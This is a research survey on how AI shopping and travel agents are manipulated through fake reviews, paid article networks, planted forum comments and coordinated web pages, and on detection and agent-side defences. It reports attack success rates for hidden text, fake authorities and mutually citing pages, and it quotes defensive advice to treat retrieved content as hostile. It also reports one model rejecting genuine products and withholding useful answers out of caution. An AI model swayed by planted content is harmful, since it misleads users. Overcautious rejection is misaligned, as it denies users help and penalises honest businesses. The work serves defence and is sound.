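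A hotel can distort its rating without any fake reviews by choosing which guests to invite to leave one. Suppose 60 of its 100 guests would give it five stars and the other 40 would give it two. The average across all guests is 3.8. If the hotel invites only guests who seemed happy at checkout, and guesses correctly each time, its average is 5.0. Every review is genuine, and no detector of spammer groups would find anything wrong.

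Warnings are probably more useful to an agent than marks of approval. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) studies the alerts that Yelp and Tripadvisor post when they catch a business trying to manipulate its reviews. CNBC reports that Tripadvisor lowers an offender's ranking for a year and puts a red badge on repeat offenders' listings. Such alerts can rest on IP addresses and other evidence that no agent could obtain, and a site presumably has little reason to accuse a business without good grounds.

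But alerts are rare. Yelp issued only 363 alerts for suspicious reviews and 128 for paid ones in all of 2025. Tripadvisor warned roughly 9,000 businesses in 2024 for offering incentives, but a private warning doesn't help an agent. Alerts also don't help if the agent reads only the score. The consumer group Which? found a business that still had a score of 4.9 from 974 reviews after Trustpilot had publicly flagged it for misleading behaviour. An agent that received only the score would have ranked it near the top.

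### Paid access and blocked crawlers

Since September 2025, Trustpilot has sold access to all its reviews through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. This access is closer to a crawler's view than a page or a snippet is, and might let a developer look for groups. Most AI systems don't seem to reach Trustpilot this way. Seer Interactive's *Study of 800K AI Responses* found that 99.5% of Trustpilot citations in AI answers came through ordinary search results. The study isn't independent, because Seer is a marketing agency that produced a white paper with Trustpilot. But its finding fits how the research agents in the last section gathered sources.

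Amazon, by contrast, had blocked every major operator of language models from its site by the end of 2025, according to Forrester's *Agentic Commerce's Success Centers On Overcoming Key Frontiers In Consumer Trust*. In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced an agreement on customised models for Amazon's own consumer applications. AI News describes the deal as covering infrastructure and model development, which wouldn't by itself let OpenAI's agents read Amazon reviews. An agent that can't read a product's Amazon reviews may rely instead on forum posts about the product, which may be easier to plant.

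Other systems give agents access to shops but no information about whom to trust. AI News reports that Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol lets an agent retrieve product data and take a purchase as far as checkout. An agent with this access could still choose the wrong product.

Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes a prototype that avoids customer reviews. A kitchen-shopping agent helping someone choose a blender connects to the organisation's server, finds its blender ratings and pays for them. Spammers can't post to those ratings, because Consumer Reports tests the products itself. No organisation can test every hotel, though, and a new hotel may have only customer reviews.

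### What the law requires

A US Federal Trade Commission rule announced in 2024 bans fake consumer reviews. According to an opinion piece by Trustpilot's chief executive (Fortune, 2024), the rule was in force by October 2024, with civil penalties of up to $50,000 for businesses that knowingly break it. The penalties may deter some sellers, but an agent choosing a hotel may read fake reviews months before the seller is penalized.

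The UK rules are more relevant to agents because they also require publishers to act. Since April 2025, it has been illegal to submit or buy fake reviews, or to hide that someone was rewarded for writing a review. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the rules, defines a fake as a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Under that definition, the guest who uses a chatbot to describe a real stay has not written a fake review.

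The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), its guidance for businesses, tells publishers to take reasonable and proportionate steps to find and remove fakes. Its examples of warning signs could have come from the research literature. They include different reviewers with the same email or IP address, networks of reviewers who cover the same products, and a spike of very positive or negative reviews. The guidance also contains several provisions that should improve what an agent reads:

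- When a site removes fakes, it should correct its star ratings, rankings and AI-generated summaries.
- A site should consider excluding a suspicious review from the overall rating while it investigates.
- A site may let people see a reviewer's public history, but must not rely on them to do the policing.
- A site may put a prominent warning on the page of a business that has benefited from fakes.

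The guidance counts search services as publishers, so the duty applies to them as well as to review sites. An agent that tells its user that a hotel averages 4.6 stars seems to be doing much the same thing as a search engine. Its developer may therefore have a similar duty, although the guidance doesn't name AI agents among its examples. It is unclear what would be "proportionate" for a developer that has only the retrieved text.

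Enforcement is at an early stage. After checking more than 100 publishers, the CMA wrote to 54, and 90% of those made changes. In March 2026, it opened five investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 10% of a company's global turnover. The CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews* lists the concerns:

| Company | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader and Feefo | Whether some one-star reviews went unpublished and uncounted |
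| Just Eat | Whether its system inflated some star ratings |
| Dignity | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered discounts for five-star reviews without disclosure |

The CMA has not concluded that any of the five broke the law, and all the cases were still open in October (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). None appears to involve a ring of fake accounts. If the concerns about Autotrader, Feefo and Just Eat prove correct, the platforms themselves distorted the ratings, and an agent would have been wrong to trust those ratings, however good the platforms' fake-review filters were.

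The law also applies to agents as products. When Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that suppliers must tell customers about an agent's risks and limitations. A developer that knows its agent can't check the reviews behind a booking should arguably tell users so, although this would not make the reviews more reliable.

### Why sites withhold account data

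Sites could address this by giving agents the data that now stay on the platform, but they have commercial reasons to refuse. Reviews bring customers to a shop's own pages, and Trustpilot treats its 361 million reviews as a competitive advantage. Trustpilot also earns its money from subscriptions by the businesses under review, and eCommerceNews reports that it sells them tools for becoming more visible in AI answers. A site with these incentives may prefer that agents use its reviews rather than doubt them.

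The privacy reasons are stronger, because people review clinics, lawyers and employers, and some businesses would like to know who criticised them. A client of a London law firm told Which? that they were offered a £300 goodwill payment only on condition that a negative review came down. If any agent could request the device or payment records behind a review, so could an agent working for the law firm. Yelp reports that in 2025 it avoided handing over personal information for 99% of the accounts subject to legal demands.

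The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) argues that agents are "only as effective as the information they can access" and supports schemes for moving data between companies. Those schemes concern data belonging to the agent's own user, who can consent, and not data about reviewers, who have not consented to an agent inspecting their accounts.

A site could share its findings but keep the underlying records private. For example, it could report that eight of a hotel's 40 reviews came from accounts that share devices, without identifying the accounts or the devices. An agent could then weigh those eight reviews as a single source. Competing companies already exchange more sensitive information than this. Amazon's *The Coalition for Trusted Reviews brings industry leaders together* describes a group whose members, including Booking.com and Expedia, tell one another about networks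 of fraudsters.

Spammers could misuse even this kind of summary by posting a few reviews, asking an agent whether the hotel's count of linked accounts had risen, and changing their methods until it stopped rising. A site could make that harder by updating the count only once a month, but a new hotel's fake reviews could then influence agents for up to a month before the count reflected them.

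## Detecting coordinated websites and forum posts

A booking site can count linked accounts because every review passes through it. But planning agents also read travel guides, "best of" lists and forum threads, and no single company holds the account data behind all of them. Detecting coordinated groups among these sources requires substitutes for the reviewer, product and review date that review-based methods use.

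### From reviewers to websites

A crawler can observe a rough equivalent for each part of a review record:

| On a review site | On the open web | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer account | Website or forum account | A website may have hundreds of writers |
| Product | Promoted brand | A program must work out which brand a page is promoting |
| Star rating | Place in a ranking, or tone | Most pages give no number |
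| Review date | Date a crawler first saw the page | The crawler may arrive late |
| Device or IP address | Shared hosting, domain registration, templates, tracking codes or links | Unrelated sites share many of these |

The date a crawler first saw a page is more reliable than the date printed on it, which the owner can choose. But the first-seen date shows only that the page existed by then. If a crawler discovers a five-year-old site today, all of the site's articles get the same first-seen date and look as if they were published in a burst.

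The right unit also depends on where the text appears. It is the whole site when the site is small and has one owner, but on Reddit it has to be the account, because millions of unrelated people post at the same web address.

### Three sites and three unknown brands

Suppose three new travel sites recommend the same little-known hotel, travel insurer and suitcase maker. An honest blog also recommends the hotel, and an honest magazine recommends the suitcases.

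| Brand | Who recommends it | First seen |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Sites 1, 2 and 3, and the blog | 3–6 March |
| Travel insurer | Sites 1, 2 and 3 | 10–12 April |
| Suitcase maker | Sites 1, 2 and 3, and the magazine | 2–5 May |

In an index that covers all three brands, sites 1, 2 and 3 have three brands in common, which meets GSRank's minimum for a candidate group. An agent choosing a hotel sees only the first row, where every source shares exactly one brand with the others, so their histories give the agent no reason to trust the blog more than the three sites.

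Three shared brands would mean little for large publishers, since two magazines that each recommend 2,000 brands could easily have 300 in common. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem with popular posts on Twitter. They listed the posts each account had shared, gave popular posts less weight, and linked accounts whose lists had a high cosine similarity.

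The same weighting works for brands. A common formula gives a brand the weight ln(*N*/*m*), where *N* is the number of sites in the index and *m* is the number that recommend the brand. Suppose the index has 10,000 sites and each of the three travel sites also recommends 27 popular brands as camouflage, a different 27 on each site. If 1,000 sites recommend each popular brand, its weight is 2.3, while the three unknown brands have weights of about 8. The similarity between any two of the three sites is then 0.57. Without the weights, it would be 0.10, less than the 0.15 for the two magazines.

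An agent could build up some of this knowledge by remembering what it has read. Suppose that hotels in this town, travel insurance and suitcases each come up in one question in 1,000, and that each of the three sites turns up whenever its topic does. On average, the agent would have to answer about 1,800 questions before it had seen all three brands. That would take seven years for a person who asks five questions a week, but about four hours for a service that answers 10,000 a day. A useful memory would therefore have to combine pages retrieved for many users, although it need not record who asked for them.

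For each page, the memory or outside index would need to record the site or account, the brand promoted, the date the page was first seen, its title, and any identifying details such as a tracking code. Without an index, an agent could open each site's archive and look for other brands the sites have in common. This would work here, but the agent would have to read four archives to choose one hotel. It would fail if the campaign's owner used a separate set of sites for each client.

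### A paid network traced through its clients

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, built an index of this kind for a real network in China. The network sells articles that promote a client's brand and publishes them where AI assistants are likely to find them. The researchers traced it on three platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai:

1. They invented a company, ordered two promotional articles about it, and started from the accounts that published them.
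2. They collected each account's other articles and used a language model to pick out likely client names from the titles.
3. They kept names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing.
4. They searched the platforms for those names and listed every account that had used one in a title.
5. They accepted an account if it had posted since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions. It had promoted several clients, shared a title with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then searched the accepted accounts for more names.

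The search found 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed 1,985 of them and identified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion, mostly by inference from titles and account histories. Step 5 doesn't depend on whether an article sounds deceptive, and most of the articles read like ordinary ones.

To test the rule, an annotator labelled a sample of Bilibili accounts based on their full article lists. On the 72 accounts with a definite label, the rule's precision and recall were both 92.3%. If these percentages come from simple counts, they and the reported margin of error imply that about 65 of the 72 accounts belonged to the network. That leaves too few honest accounts to estimate a false positive rate, and precision could be much lower on a site where most accounts are honest.

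The posting dates are better evidence of coordination. For the typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when one account posted about the client, other accounts did too. When the researchers shifted each account's posting dates at random, the figure was 29.4%. The difference was statistically significant for 98 of 175 clients, so timing alone would have missed many of the campaigns. Same-day posting was one of the grounds for accepting an account, which could have inflated the result, but the result held when the researchers left out accounts accepted on that ground alone.

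Individual accounts also looked odd once their histories were available. One account, which had a name like a news outlet's, had three followers and had published 915 paid articles for 44 clients. An assistant that cited one of these articles would have seen only a single recommendation from what looked like a news source.

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants for recommendations in categories the network had targeted. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Counting copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and counting every page that names the client raises it to 20%, though some of those pages are surely genuine coverage. The network's own accounts wrote 18% of the pages cited by Wenxin, the assistant from the Chinese search company Baidu, and none of those cited by ChatGPT.

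Most of the assistants reached the network mainly through copies on other websites. A copy may show the name of a news portal and omit the original account, so an index must match copies to originals before it can use the account's history. The researchers matched them by title, which can miss a copy with a new headline.

These citations show that the assistants read the network's articles, but not that the articles changed what the assistants recommended. In a larger set of questions, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68% of the time. Clients with more articles were not named more often.

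### Shared infrastructure

Someone who runs many websites may reuse the same email address or visitor-tracking code on all of them. In *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors*, Shimamura, Matsugaya and colleagues (2025) grouped fake online shops aimed at Japanese customers by linking domains that shared an email address, a tracking ID or a server that recorded visits. Their data covered 692,865 fake shops on 105,286 domains.

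The first pass produced 1,118 groups, the largest with 38,698 domains. But a single shared item can join two groups that are otherwise unrelated, so the researchers checked whether removing any one email address, domain or tracking ID would split a group. After splitting such groups and discarding small ones, they had 17 groups, the largest with 16,314 domains. Nobody knows how many gangs there were, so the accuracy of the grouping can't be measured.

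All these shops were already known to be fake. On sites that could be genuine, a shared tracking code might belong to a web designer with many honest clients. Operators can also hide their connections. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams conducted by message, found 13 scammers using the same domain, but also found that scammers disguised shared servers and regularly changed their cryptocurrency addresses.

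Infrastructure can also make a single site look suspicious. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, trained a classifier on 33 features, such as a domain's age, registrar and hosting provider. They used about 550 each of disinformation sites, genuine news sites and other sites. The AUROC for disinformation was 0.95.

They then ran the classifier for five days on 1.3 million websites. They checked 100 of the sites it had labelled disinformation, and only five actually were disinformation sites, a precision of 5%. One likely reason is that disinformation sites are far rarer on the web than in the training data. Another is that about two thirds of the disinformation sites in the training data had shut down, while all the news sites were still running, so the classifier may have learned to recognise dead sites. Hounsel and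 colleagues considered 5% good enough for a system whose results people would check, but an agent that discarded every flagged site would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

These features make deception harder. A campaign can't give a new domain a ten-year history, so it has to register domains years in advance or buy old ones. Registration and certificate records are often public, so an agent could look up the ages of the three travel sites while answering a single query. To see a site's tracking code, the agent would need the page's source code, which is usually missing from the text that a search tool returns. It would then need an index to find other sites with the same tracking code.

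### Links from trusted sites

Links between sites are another kind of evidence, and search engines have long used them against spam. In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) assumed that good sites rarely link to bad ones. One of the researchers examined 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178 that had a clear owner, such as a university, government body or company. The program starts by giving all the trust to these "seeds". In each round, a site passes 85% of its trust, split equally, to the sites it links to, and the seeds receive a fixed amount of new trust. For example, a site with a trust score of 0.01 and ten links gives each linked site 0.00085.

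The researchers ran 20 rounds of the method on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista and checked the results on a sample of 748 sites. They divided the ranking into 20 bands, with the most trusted sites in the first. The top five bands contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, a similar method without trusted seeds, spam made up nearly 20% of the second band. The benefit was smaller further down the ranking. In the top ten bands together, 86% of the checked sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

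TrustRank can prevent a group of sites from gaining trust through links to one another, although it does not identify the group. If no trusted site links to any of the three travel sites, directly or through other sites, their trust scores stay at zero. The honest blog may also have a score of zero. About 43% of the sites in the AltaVista data had no incoming links, and TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad.

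Sites that anyone can post on create the opposite problem. Gyöngyi and colleagues warn that a spammer can post links on a respectable, unmoderated message board and so receive some of its trust. They also excluded sites that hosted many people's personal pages from their test, because they could not label such a site as a whole good or bad. An agent that trusts everything on Reddit because Reddit has many incoming links has the same problem on a larger scale, since it also trusts what spammers post there.

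### Counting copies once

An agent can discount agreement between sources if it finds that they copied from one another or from a common source, even without proof that they are dishonest. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to estimate whether sources copied from the facts they give. If a hotel has 180 rooms, two accurate travel guides will agree on that number without copying. If both give 212, one probably copied from the other, because there are many possible wrong numbers and independent errors would rarely match.

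Suppose two sources share *t* true values and *f* false values and disagree on *d* others. The probability that they are dependent is 1/(1 + *R*), where

*R* = ((1 − α)/α) × ((1 − ε)/(1 − ε + *c*ε))ᵗ × (ε/(*cn* + ε − *c*ε))ᶠ × (1/(1 − *c*))ᵈ

Here α is the probability of dependence before looking at the data, ε is the error rate of an independent source, *c* is the share of a copier's values that it copies, and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. Dong and colleagues used α = 0.2, ε = 0.2, *c* = 0.8 and *n* = 100 for their main test, which gives these probabilities:

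| Shared true values | Shared false values | Different values | Probability of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 44% |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 99.7% |

One shared error counts for far more than ten shared correct answers, but only because the formula assumes 100 equally likely errors. If there were only two plausible wrong answers, such as the hotel's room counts before two renovations, the formula would give 67% for one shared error.

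Finding the copiers and finding the false values each depend on the other, so the program starts with a simple vote, estimates which sources copied, reduces their votes and repeats. With *c* at 0.8, a source that copies from one other source adds 0.2 of a vote. If sites 2 and 3 copied a false claim from site 1, the claim would have 1.4 votes instead of 3, and two independent sources that agreed on the truth could outvote it.

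Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. A simple vote among the stores gave the right authors for 71 of the 100. Allowing for copying between stores raised this to 83, and also allowing for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89.

They also simulated attackers who wanted to change a fact on which 25 other sources had data. Even 1,000 attackers could not change one fact if 999 of them copied everything from the other, original attacker. But six succeeded when the copiers took only half of their values from the original and picked the rest at random. If the original attacker was accurate about everything else and the others copied 80% of its data, four attackers could change one fact, but more than 700 were needed to change five.

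Praise is harder to check because "the best hotel in town" has no true value to compare it with. But promotional articles often include unusual details. On Bilibili, Tang and colleagues found 254 article titles, from 107 accounts, that described bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the network's client as king. An agent that finds this phrase on five retrieved pages can infer that the pages probably share a source, even if it knows nothing about the sites' histories. This evidence weakens if honest cyclists start to repeat the slogan.

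Sometimes pages visibly depend on one another, as in SearchGEO's chains of citations, which a program could follow back to one claim. Chen and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, but point out that an attacker writes a few pages once, while an agent has to check its sources for every question. A shared index could do much of this checking in advance, leaving less work for the agent.

### When honest sources agree

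Honest publishers can also look like a coordinated group because they share text, timing and infrastructure. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report on the same morning, and Hounsel and colleagues found that news companies often use one security certificate for all their subsidiaries.

*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) grouped websites by how stories spread between them, using stories that came mainly from unreliable or mixed-quality sites. The two largest groups were 885 fairly mainstream and tabloid sites and 492 local news sites. Another group had 338 sites with names like those of local newspapers, all of which had used Epik, a domain registrar popular with misinformation sites. The method found all three groups, but only the registration records made the third look suspicious.

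Ordinary people can coordinate openly as well. Pacheco and colleagues searched Twitter for accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that campaigned for gun control. They stress that their method detects coordination, not bad intent, and recommend that a person inspect each group. They also warn that a news site's "share" button produces identical posts from unconnected people.

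Genuine popularity is easier to allow for. If thousands of sites recommend a famous hotel, the weighting described earlier makes their agreement count for little as evidence of a group. Timing is less reliable, because reviewers often publish at the same time when a product launches. The random shifts that Tang and colleagues used show that accounts posted together more often than chance would explain, but not whether the cause was a shopping festival or an order from a marketing agency.

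An agent should therefore treat copying and deception differently. If 200 newspapers print the same news agency report, the agent can keep the report and count it as one source. It can do the same with the three travel sites, even if it never learns whether someone paid them. Wrongly counting sources as one also harms an honest business less than deleting them would. If five bloggers independently praise a hotel in its opening week and the agent counts them as one, the hotel loses four endorsements but stays on the list.

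Labels should apply to individual articles as well as publishers. Tang and colleagues set aside 51 accounts that met their conditions but belonged to genuine news outlets carrying sponsored content. A single label for each outlet would either block its real reporting or let its paid articles through.

### When behaviour can replace text

Whether an agent can do without text signals depends on how much the campaign reuses:

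| Campaign | Behavioural evidence | Can it replace text signals? |
|---|---|---|
| The same sites promote many clients | Shared brands and dates | Yes, with an index |
| One owner runs many sites | Shared emails, tracking codes or registration | Often, unless the owner hides them |
| Many accounts promote one brand in a week | Visible dates | Only partly, since a launch can look the same |
| New, unconnected sites promote one brand slowly | Almost none | No |
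| One comment on a trusted page | The page's own good record | No |
| Genuine forum users take payment | Ordinary histories | No |

Repeated campaigns are the best case for detection, and they seem to be common because vendors make money by reusing what they have built. In the Chinese network, 57% of the 320 lesser-known clients came back for at least three campaigns. Vendors can also change their wording more easily than their accounts. In March 2026, a national broadcast in China exposed the use of ranked lists to influence AI assistants. By September, such lists had fallen from half of the network's paid articles on Bilibili to 18%. The bicycle maker's campaign changed its style within days, mostly through accounts that were already promoting the company. A filter for "top ten" titles would have missed most of the new articles, but a list of known accounts would have caught many of them.

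Such a list needs regular updates. Of the accounts that joined the network in 2025, 56% had published no paid articles in the 60 days before the researchers' last check. Tang and colleagues also estimate that the search found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts it could have reached through clients' names, so the list was incomplete from the start.

Campaigns that span several platforms are harder to follow, but shared links can connect the accounts involved. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) compares accounts on different platforms by the web addresses they share. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) used similar evidence to pick out 34 highly coordinated accounts from a network of about 2,000. Many had nearly identical profile pictures and descriptions, often with links to the same outside websites. Forum accounts that recommend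 a hotel by name without linking to it would leave no shared addresses to compare.

A single comment on a trusted page, like those Zhang and colleagues tested, can evade all these methods because the comment doesn't change the page's age, hosting or incoming links. An unusual date may help reveal the comment, such as a new recommendation at the end of a five-year-old thread, but honest people revive old threads too, and a search snippet may not include the date.

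Paid forum users, like bribed hotel guests, have ordinary histories, so an index can connect them only if an agency reuses them for several clients. If a hotel pays five forum regulars once each over several months, the only link between them in the index is that they all recommended the hotel, which satisfied guests would also do.

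## Screening and weighing text at the agent

Paid forum regulars, a single planted comment and a handful of new, unconnected websites all leave so little behavioural evidence that an agent may have only the retrieved text to judge by. It can try to recognise and remove manipulated items, or assume that some will get through and limit how much any one item can change its answer.

### Filters for unlikely text

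A common filter against planted documents measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. The filter works well against attackers who use automated search to find strings of words that push a model towards some answer, because those strings usually read like gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues planted short recommendations in forum snippets and tested whether such a filter would catch them. They used three measures of fluency to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine snippets of similar length. The AUROC was 0.675 for perplexity, 0.650 for Binoculars (a detector of AI-written text), and 0.615 for a score based on how highly the model ranked each word.

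These figures are low, and they still overstate how well the usual filter would work. The planted text was more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter would get an AUROC of 0.675 by flagging the more fluent snippets. The usual filter flags the less fluent ones, so its AUROC would be 0.325 to 0.385, which is worse than guessing. It would discard posts by people who write in fragments and keep the advertisements. Reversing the filter would help slightly, but it would penalise honest people who write well, and a spammer could get past it by adding a few spelling mistakes.

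Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports by measuring how closely each manipulated report resembled the one the same agent wrote without the planted text. Average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic. The clean pairs are a weak baseline because they answered differently worded questions and would have differed anyway. Comparing whole reports was also unlikely to reveal the attack, which adds one recommendation and leaves the rest alone. In normal use, an agent has no clean version of its report to compare with.

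### A second model as the judge

An agent could instead ask a language model whether each retrieved text looks manipulated. Zhang and colleagues calculated that, for their three research agents, judging only user-generated pages would add 1.4 to 5.3 model calls per question, an increase of 7–11%. Judging every retrieved page would add 5.9 to 28.4 calls, an increase of 33–61%. The bill would probably rise by a smaller percentage, because judging a 25-word snippet takes much less computing than writing a report.

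They did not measure how accurate the judge would be. A small classifier trained for the job would take less compute, but they point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine forum posts to train it on. It would also lag behind new attacks and might discard honest advice just for naming a brand.

Yao and colleagues tested a judge, which they call an anti-fraud agent. It runs on GPT-4o and works at both stages where fraud can enter their travel planner. Before the planner ranks the hotels, the judge reads the list and notes anything suspicious about each one. Before the planner confirms its choice, the judge reads each message that argues for switching and replies either "No concern" or with a reason for concern and advice to keep the original booking. The planner sees the judge's notes and replies but makes the decision itself.

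Most models' defence rates rose by at least 40%, with the clearest gains among the weaker models. However, the judge, GPT-4o, often lowered the overall rate for stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's weaknesses are to blame, and their earlier results support this. When ranking a mixed list of four real and four invented hotels without help, GPT-4o put a real one first only 22% of the time, compared with 50% for picking at random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 68% of the time. A planner that relies on a judge more easily fooled than itself may accept fakes it would otherwise have rejected.

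The judge's instructions also make the confirmation test easier than real use. They begin with the statement that the traveller "has already selected a safe and reliable flight or hotel" and is now receiving messages that try to change this choice. That was always true in the experiment, because every message came from a scammer. In real use, the chosen hotel may have bedbugs, and the message may be an honest warning from a past guest. The judge's advice to keep the original booking would then be wrong. Since the test contained no honest warnings, the judge's false positive rate is unknown.

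### Blocking the sites where anyone can post

Blocking user-generated content requires no judgment about individual posts. Zhang and colleagues stopped one of their agents, Co-STORM, from reading eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions again. This removes any text planted on those sites, and the measured loss was small:

| | All sites | Eight sites blocked |
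|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations per report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words per report | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so its reports rested on fewer sources.

The quality score may miss most of what a user would lose. Another language model produced the score by rating each report's coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. Zhang and colleagues warn that such ratings mainly reflect how well the agent's own model writes. That model can write a fluent page about Austin's restaurants as easily from ten sources as from twelve. The diversity measure compares the sources' topics and largely does not distinguish a restaurant's own website from a regular customer's account of a bad meal. A better test would check whether people who followed the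 recommendations were satisfied, or whether the report mentioned problems that only customers knew about.

The loss would be greater for a hotel planner. Guest reviews on booking sites are user-generated too, and a planner that blocked them would have little besides the hotels' own descriptions. A spammer could also move to a forum not on the list, or publish a travel site, which counts as an ordinary website even if a marketing agency owns it.

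### Telling the agent to be careful

The cheapest defence is a paragraph of advice. Chen and colleagues adapted one from the security guidelines of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes advice on software security. It tells the agent to rank sources by the strength of their evidence and check that web addresses are authentic, to find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and to treat everything it retrieves as potentially hostile. They tried it on three of the more vulnerable models. The table shows the attack success rate before and after:

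| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds together | 31.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 12.9% | 17.4% → 6.1% |
| Hidden text with false claims | 18% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Page that poses as an authority | 27% → 25% | 23% → 18% | 25% → 5% |
| Three pages that agree | 73% → 55% | 34% → 14% | 30% → 7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 66% → 68% | 61% → 45% | 45% → 25% |

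The advice eliminated the hidden-text attack on Gemini, but Gemini still recommended the attacker's brand in more than half of the cases where three pages agreed. The advice made no real difference when pages cited one another, since the rise from 66% to 68% is a single case out of 44. This may be because the advice is to require two or three independent sources, and a fake authority, a review and a forum post look independent. An agent can follow this advice only if it can tell whether sources are independent.

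The software around the model also changed the results. When Chen and colleagues ran the models inside the agent program OpenClaw with nearly default settings, the page posing as an authority succeeded less often against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but its success rate against Gemini rose from 27% to 59%. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work on another, or even on the same model in a different program.

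### When caution rejects real products

Chen and colleagues did not measure how often their advice made an agent reject something genuine. They ran their side test on OpenClaw add-ons without the advice, so the false rejections there came from Claude Sonnet 4.6's own caution. Claude rejected the program or its add-ons in eight of the ten cases and gave no useful answer in the other two.

Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers rewrote four of the tasks so that the add-on only read information, for example by summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped calling the product fake but still withheld a useful answer in three of the four cases. It made no false rejections in three questions about a different agent program or in eight about ordinary developer tools. The problem may therefore be specific to OpenClaw, but there were too few questions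 to estimate how common such rejections are.

The same mistake would hurt new businesses. A hotel that opened last month and one that a scammer invented both have few reviews, no long history and a name the model never saw in training. An agent can get an attack success rate of zero by recommending only famous chains. The fall in MiniMax's rate from 17.4% to 6.1% could therefore come from better judgment or from a general reluctance to name unfamiliar brands. A test would need to include obscure but genuine businesses to tell these apart.

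### The arithmetic of removing items

Suppose an agent retrieves 20 items, one of them manipulated, and has a detector that catches 80% of manipulated items and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. This detector would be much better than any of the fluency filters. On average, it would correctly flag 0.8 items per search and wrongly flag 1.9, so only about 30% of its flags would be right. The manipulated item would still get through in 20% of searches, and if the detector's mistakes are independent, 86% of searches would lose at least one genuine item.

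Now suppose that five of the 20 items are pages from one campaign. The detector correctly flags four of them on average and wrongly flags 1.5 genuine items, so 73% of its flags are right. But the campaign is also more likely to get a page past the detector. If the detector judges each page separately and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

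One manipulated page that survives screening may be enough for the attack to succeed. Chen and colleagues measured success rates on Gemini 3 Flash of 39%, 55% and 77% for one, two and three pages. If those rates applied to the pages that survive screening, and a fourth or fifth page did not raise the rate further, the campaign would succeed about 32% of the time. The detector would have removed 80% of the manipulated pages but cut the attack success rate by only a little more than half, from 77% to 32%.

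The campaign is much less likely to get through if the agent knows that the five pages belong together, say from an index of shared clients or tracking codes, and removes all of them when it catches one. The detector would then have to miss all five, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

This figure depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that the detector's mistakes are independent. Pages from one campaign may share a writer or a language model, so a detector that misses one may miss the rest for the same reason. Suppose one campaign in ten uses a style that the detector can't recognise, and the detector catches 89% of pages from the other campaigns, which keeps its overall detection rate at 80%. All five pages then pass about 10% of the time, over 300 times as often as if the mistakes were independent. If the detector always classified all five pages the same way,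 they would all pass 20% of the time.

The second assumption is that the agent always links the pages. If it links them only half the time and judges them separately otherwise, at least one page gets through in about 34% of cases.

Removing whole groups also makes false positives worse. Suppose the agent links five honest pages by mistake, perhaps because one web designer built all five sites. With a 10% false positive rate, the chance that the detector flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the agent would then remove all five. It can reduce that risk by waiting for more than one flag:

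| Flags needed to remove the group | Fake group of five escapes | Honest group of five removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.9% |

This calculation also assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. If they are, waiting for a second flag seems well worth it, because the fake group still rarely passes and the honest group passes 92% of the time.

Attackers can design real campaigns to stay under such thresholds. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) studies a screen that checks documents as they enter a searchable collection, looking for suspicious patterns in single documents and across whole batches. Coordinated uploads designed to avoid detection still took an average of 4.5 of the top ten search results. Tightening the screen did not help at any false positive rate up to 10%. The screen stopped the attack only when it also flagged every batch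 of honest documents on the same topic.

### Counting each claim once

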